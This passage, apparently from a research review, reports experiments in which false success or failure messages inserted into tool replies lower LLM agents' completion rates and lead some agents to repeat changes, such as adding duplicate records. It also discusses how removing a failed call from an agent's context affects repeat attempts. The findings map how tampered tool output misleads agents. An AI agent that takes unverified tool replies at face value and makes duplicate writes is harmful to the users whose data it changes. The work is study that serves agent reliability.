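| Success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A false success message lowered the completion rate by 17 points, and a false failure message lowered it by 10. After a false failure message, agents sometimes made the same change twice. In tasks where the change had added a record, Sonnet 5 added a duplicate in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true success message. The effect of the success message clearly depended on the true state for seven of the eight models tested, all except GPT-4o-mini.

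This is unusually direct evidence that an invented event can cause an agent to fail. The invented event may also have made agents stop early. Only four of the 1,040 runs reached the 30-step limit, so the agents probably ended most of the failed runs themselves. The paper does not separate runs that stopped without making the change from runs that failed for another reason. The false entry was in a tool's reply, which an agent may trust more than its own summary.

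When the message falsely reported success, the agents still repeated the request in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the change had actually been made, so they did not rely on the message alone. The wording may also have affected the results, because the failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed, while the success message was often just a short confirmation.

Deleting a failed action has its own risks. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models just after a tool call had failed. With the failed call in the history, they repeated it word for word in 19% of cases, although it had never been their first choice before the attempt. Removing the call and letting the agent try again made exact repeats 2.6 times as common and did not raise the success rate. The paper recommends changing the context after a failure without showing the failed call again. A memory summary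 could do this by describing what went wrong and which effects still need fixing.
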